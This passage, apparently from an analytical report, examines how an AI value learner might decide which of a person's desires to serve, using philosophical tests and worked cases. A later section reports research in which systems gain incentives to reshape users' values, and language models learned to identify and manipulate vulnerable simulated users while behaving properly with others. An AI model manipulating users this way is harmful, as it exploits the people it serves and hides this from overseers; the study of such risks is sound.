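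The test works less well when someone's considered view seems less their own than the desire it rejects. The encyclopedia describes a woman who concludes that she has an overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, but can't recognise herself in doing so. A machine that relied on her conclusion would discount her wish to keep the child.

A machine could also satisfy the test in the wrong way. *It's Easy Being Free* points out that someone whose desires conflict can end the conflict by giving up the second-order desire. If designers scored the machine on how well the smoker's desires agreed, it would persuade him not to mind his craving, because that might take an afternoon while curing the craving might take a year.

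### Who approves the approval?

It isn't obvious why second-order desires should have authority over first-order ones. The smoker wants to lose his craving, but he may also wish he wanted that less, because worrying about his health is making him miserable. That wish is a third-order desire, and he could have a fourth-order desire that opposes it, and so on.

Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series by making a decisive commitment to one of the desires. The philosopher Gary Watson called this answer arbitrary in 1975, and Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* reports that Frankfurt later admitted his account was "terribly obscure". Frankfurt then appealed to people's satisfaction with their motives, by which he meant an absence of "restlessness or resistance", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. Scanlon thinks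 Frankfurt gradually changed the subject from the question of which desires are a person's own to the question of what a healthy mind is like.

Satisfaction ends the series, because an absence of resistance isn't another desire that needs approval. But a machine using this version would keep anything that a person had stopped resisting, including the desire to smoke in someone who has failed to quit nine times and no longer minds.

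People also learn what to endorse, often from the same rewards that taught them what to want. The retired bookkeeper may approve of her thrift because her father praised her for it when she was six. Holton adds that someone could use a chip or hypnosis to implant a second-order desire, or one of any higher order.

An ordinary upbringing can have a similar effect. Suppose a man who grew up in a church that condemned homosexuality loves another man and wishes he didn't. His love conflicts with a second-order desire, as the smoker's craving does, so the test discounts both. Most people would agree with the test about the craving but not about the love, so they are relying on something besides endorsement. Perhaps it matters to them that the smoker's wish to quit rests on facts about cigarettes, while the other man's wish rests on a doctrine he might give up if he examined it.

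### Desires that survive the facts

The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test of this sort in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), but he applied it directly to the desire. He called it cognitive psychotherapy, though it needs no therapist. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Brandt ruled out praise, blame, reward, punishment and even relaxation exercises because he wanted only facts and logic to influence the result. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that a desire is irrational if it wouldn't survive this treatment and rational otherwise. Brandt applied the test to things people want for their own sake, so it suits acquired ends.

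The test comes from conditioning theory, according to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Brandt thought that people acquire desires through pairing and then extend them to whatever resembles the thing they learned to like. Further conditioning can undo a desire, and so can noticing how its object differs from what the person first liked. Brandt relied mainly on noticing such differences.

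Piper's example is an adult with an overwhelming craving for condensed milk, which she was given along with comfort as an infant. The craving may shrink if she keeps reminding herself that milk isn't affection and that her friends can give her affection. Brandt was also suspicious of desires that rest on a false belief, on advertising or on one untypical experience, such as avoiding all dogs after a single bite.

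Brandt's test might help in cases that Bernheim and Rangel's framework can't settle. In another of Piper's examples, a twenty-year-old who badly wants to start smoking knows that at sixty he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but sixty is too far off to worry him. He already has the information, but picturing the hospital ward every morning for a month might change what he wants.

### Why stubborn desires pass

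But the test measures how easily a desire weakens, which may have little to do with whether it should. Suppose each session of reflection weakens a desire by a fixed fraction. A woman's fondness for Christmas carols starts at 5 and loses a fifth of its strength each time she reminds herself that she likes them only because they used to come with presents. A drinker's craving starts at 10 and is so ingrained that it loses only a hundredth each time he thinks about the harm to his liver.

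| Sessions of reflection | Fondness for carols | Craving for drink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 9.51 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 8.18 |
| 60 | 0.00 | 5.47 |

After twenty sessions, a machine would discount the carols and keep the craving.

Brandt was aware of both results. He accepted that a desire counts as rational if someone learned it so firmly and early that nothing can remove it. Sennett objects that this makes the alcoholic's desire rational even if he keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends. Brandt worried more that a liking for carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness might turn out to be irrational. In a passage that Piper quotes, he explains that each could in theory weaken if people kept noticing how it differed from whatever they had first found pleasant. He answered that a desire is irrational only if repeated reflection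 would actually weaken it.

Piper replies that this distinction doesn't help, since what would happen under reflection is as hypothetical as what could happen. That seems too harsh, because sugar would dissolve in tea and a pebble wouldn't, even if nobody ever drops either in. The difficulty for a machine is practical. It would have to put the person through the reflection or predict the result, and in the table, the verdict on the craving depends on how many sessions the machine allows. The result might not last either. In animals, a response that has died out in one place can return in another, so a craving that faded in a quiet room might come back at the bus stop.

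Sennett suggests that Brandt should have allowed a third category. A desire would be irrational if facts weakened it, rational if facts created or strengthened it, and non-rational if facts made no difference. A machine could treat non-rational desires as undecided. The drinker's craving would no longer count as rational just because facts failed to weaken it, but many people's love for their mothers would also be undecided. Another critic, Norman Daniels, pointed out that Brandt could have used stronger methods on clearly mistaken desires. To use such methods, a machine would have to identify those desires before it ran the test.

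A desire that does fade isn't necessarily mistaken. Sennett notes that drugs, conditioning and psychoanalysis can change desires too, so a change after reflection is poor evidence that facts could refute the desire. A climber's love of mountains might not survive a month of vivid thoughts about falling. In a related criticism, David Velleman argued in 1988 that people can represent the same facts in different ways and end up with different desires. The climber could picture the view from the summit instead of the fall. The smoker could picture a mortality table, a tumour or the relief of a cigarette after a long meeting. All are accurate, and requiring him to picture the facts vividly doesn't determine which he should dwell on or for how long.

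### Values shaped by hardship

A machine could sort a person's desires by where they came from instead of by whether the person would keep them after reflection. Philosophers have argued about the origins of desires mostly in connection with adaptive preferences, which people form in response to the options open to them. The term comes from Jon Elster, and the usual example is the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

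Suppose a woman grew up in a village with no school for girls, and at fifty she says she never wanted to read. A machine that served her stated preferences would never offer her lessons, while a machine that rejected any preference produced by hardship would ignore her answer.

In *Adaptive Preferences*, Khader warns against the strict test. Outsiders who define adaptive preferences by a lack of autonomy will find it easy to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. They may also mistake a different idea of a good life, or a sensible response to bad conditions, for a damaged preference. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of Khader's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks the problem with these preferences is that they fail to lead to flourishing lives. That view protects the woman from outsiders who think she can't speak for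 herself, but a machine using it would need an account of flourishing, which it can't get from her preferences alone.

Adaptation is also common and often healthy. A runner whose knee gives out may take up swimming and come to love it. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, goes further and argues that adaptation doesn't explain what is wrong with even the troubling ones. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) replies that some of them do involve a mistake in reasoning. The fox makes such a mistake if he treats his inability to reach the grapes as evidence that they are sour.

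Both sides may be right. The swimmer and the fox have both adapted, so adaptation can't be the fault, but the fox believes something about the grapes without evidence. A machine could check whether the woman is doing the same by arranging a free class nearby, making clear that she needn't go, and asking her again after she has sat in on a lesson. If she still isn't interested, the machine has much better evidence that she is content without reading. Until then, it should remain undecided.

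Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and unobjectionable from another. The woman's lack of interest may have kept her from getting an education at fifteen, but by fifty she may have built a life that she values and that would have been very different if she had gone to school.

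### A desire that began with a prescription

The gambler with Parkinson's disease seems to be the strongest case for an origin test. He says he wants to play and may well enjoy it, so asking him or watching his face might not reveal a problem. A machine could reason that he wouldn't gamble without his dopamine drug and conclude that the desire isn't really his.

The same reasoning would discount desires that hardly anyone would question. Suppose the drug also revived the patient's interest in the piano, which he had lost as the disease progressed. He wouldn't play without the drug either. A designer could amend the rule to keep whatever the patient cared about before he fell ill, which would keep the piano but not the slot machines. But then the machine would have to discount a deaf woman's love of opera if she first heard music through an implant at thirty.

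The rule also can't discount every desire that has a cause outside the person's control. Some philosophers, called incompatibilists, think that people don't govern their actions if such causes fully explain them. If they are right, and such causes fully explain all human action, the man governs neither his gambling nor his visits to his grandchildren, and a machine would have no reason to treat the two differently.

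The drug's effect on his thinking seems more important than the fact that it is a drug. On some accounts of self-government reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people govern themselves only if their motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons. A machine could check whether he plays less when the slots pay out less, when his pension runs low or when his wife finds the bank statements. If he plays less each time, he resembles a man with an expensive hobby. If none of these changes how much he plays, the machine has a reason to discount his desire to gamble, whether or not a drug caused it.

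Even a desire that doesn't respond to reasons can belong to the person who acts on it. The encyclopedia gives the example of Othello, who kills his wife because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. The killing would still have been his own act if he had been too jealous to take in any evidence of her innocence. Some philosophers have tried to exclude cases such as brainwashing by adding conditions on how a person came to endorse a motive. They have found it very hard to say which histories to exclude without relying on the idea of self-government they set out to explain.

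Knowing that the drug caused the gambling is still useful because it suggests an experiment. If his doctor can safely change the medicine and the urge fades, the man can decide with a clearer head whether he wants it back. But his opinion off the drug shouldn't automatically settle the question. Patients who are short of dopamine can be apathetic about things they used to love, so he might not want the piano either.

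### A machine that changes the values it serves

Other people can also give someone a value on purpose, as advertisers do, and a value learner could do it without anyone intending it to. An assistant that decides what a person sees and which requests to reward could condition that person. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, asks whether adjusting one's desires to suit the world is as sensible as adjusting the world to suit one's desires. If satisfied desires are all that counts, the two seem equally sensible. A machine built on that principle could either give a person what they want or teach them not to want it, and teaching them might be easier.

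Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what a machine would have an incentive to do under different answers to this problem. In their model, the person has a cognitive state, θ (theta), which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for an action depends on θ:

R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here, s is the situation, a is the machine's action, and s′ is the situation that follows. The action can also change θ, so one person may rate the same action differently on Monday and on Friday. A designer has to choose which rating to use before the machine can add up rewards.

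In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy material to a man called Bob. He rates this at −100 at first, but a single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further material at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone is always worth 0 to him and that the system plans three days ahead.

| Whose rating counts | Three days of conspiracy material | Leaving Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
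| Bob as he is on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 |

A system that defers to Bob's current values each day has an incentive to accept one bad day in return for many good ones. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time work in nearly this way, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They also prove a more general result for simple cases where the machine can make one irreversible change to a person's values. A machine that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the person would then give higher average ratings than the machine could ever earn without it.

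Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. It removes the incentive in Bob's case, because the material earns −100 when only the first day counts. But a system that considers only the next click has an incentive to offer clickbait, which gets the click but makes users trust the site less afterwards.

Deferring to future values is worse, because Bob's original objection never counts. Even a system that plans only one step ahead does best by converting him, since he rates the conversion after it happens. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, and suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter. Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of users were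 vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else.

Deferring to past values protects Bob as long as he starts out with no taste for conspiracy theories. If the system first encounters him after his conversion, it has an incentive to keep him converted, and to convert him again if he changes his mind. Asking him every month what he wants wouldn't necessarily help, because by then he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

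Optimizing for a person's past values can even create an incentive to change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. Once he becomes one, he dislikes the life and rates each further day of it at −10. A machine optimizing for his original ambition would push him to become a poet and then keep him from quitting.

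The numbers in these examples can't be used to distinguish good influence from bad. If the conspiracy material were replaced with piano lessons for a child who hates the first one and loves the rest, the table would stay the same, but most people would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, in which the influence would be desirable under some alternative stories. So a designer still has to decide which ways of changing a person are legitimate, the same problem that made the origin test hard to state.

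Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule meant to avoid the problem. The machine may influence someone only if every version of that person it could bring about would rate the results at least as highly as the results of doing nothing. This protects Bob, because his original self objects. But the child's original self objects to the piano lessons too, so the rule forbids them. In many situations, doing nothing is the only option the rule allows. It can also be hard to define doing nothing for a system that people already use all day.

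### Five tests on five cases

The report's five cases show how far the tests' results differ. Suppose the bookkeeper grew up in a family that often couldn't afford heating and is now proud of her savings. Suppose also that the two friends enjoy their Thursdays, the gambler enjoys playing, and the commuter still takes his old road home after a shorter one has opened. The behaviour test keeps whatever a person regularly pursues, and the liking test keeps what the person enjoys. For origin, the table uses the simple rule that discounts anything produced by a drug, hardship or someone else's design.

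| Case | Behaviour | Liking | Endorsement | Brandt's test | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper's savings | Keep | Undecided | Keep | Keep | Discount |
| Night-shift friendship | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Smoker's craving | Keep | Discount | Discount | Keep | Discount |
| Gambling on medication | Keep | Keep | Undecided | Keep | Discount |
| Old road home | Keep | Undecided | Undecided | Discount | Keep |

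The bookkeeper fails only the origin test, because hardship taught her to save. Brandt listed early poverty among the sources of irrational desires, but his test discounts her desire to save only if thinking about that poverty would weaken the desire. Piper doubts that it would, since people who have escaped poverty may look back on it and congratulate themselves. The liking test needs more information, because her pride in her balance doesn't show that she enjoys the spring ritual of moving it between banks. Her cold childhood seems a poor reason for a machine to be careless with her money, and I expect few people would accept the origin test's result here.

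The friendship passes every test, although it passes the origin test only on a generous reading. One man first sought out the other because he had no car and needed lifts, and a machine applying the test strictly might count that as hardship. The friendship passes Brandt's test assuming that neither man would care less about the other after reflecting that the lifts ended eleven years ago.

Unless more vivid reflection would remove it, the smoker's craving passes Brandt's test, because it has persisted despite his diagnosis and everything else he knows about his lungs. Sennett's three categories would leave it undecided. The liking test discounts the craving only because his last few cigarettes gave him little pleasure, and the origin test does so only because nicotine acts directly on the brain. Either test could give the wrong answer for another smoker. The liking test would keep a craving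 that someone enjoys satisfying but desperately wants to lose, and the origin test would overrule someone who smokes happily and has no wish to stop. The endorsement test discounts the craving because he wants to be free of it, and he would give the same reason himself.

The tests split differently on the gambler. His gambling passes the liking test because he enjoys it. It probably passes Brandt's test too, because knowing the odds is unlikely to remove an urge that the drug renews every day. The endorsement test is undecided, since he may hide his bank statements because he is ashamed of wanting to play or because he is afraid that someone will stop him. Only the origin test discounts the gambling, and it would discount his revived interest in the piano for the same reason. If his medicine were changed, a machine would learn more from then talking with him about what he wants than from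 any of the five verdicts.

The commuter has probably never formed an opinion about his road, so he has nothing to endorse or reject. Unless he likes the view, he would switch as soon as he thought about the shorter road, so his preference fails Brandt's test. It still passes the origin test, because ordinary repetition produced it. A machine can avoid choosing between the tests in his case by mentioning the shorter road and seeing which way he drives home.
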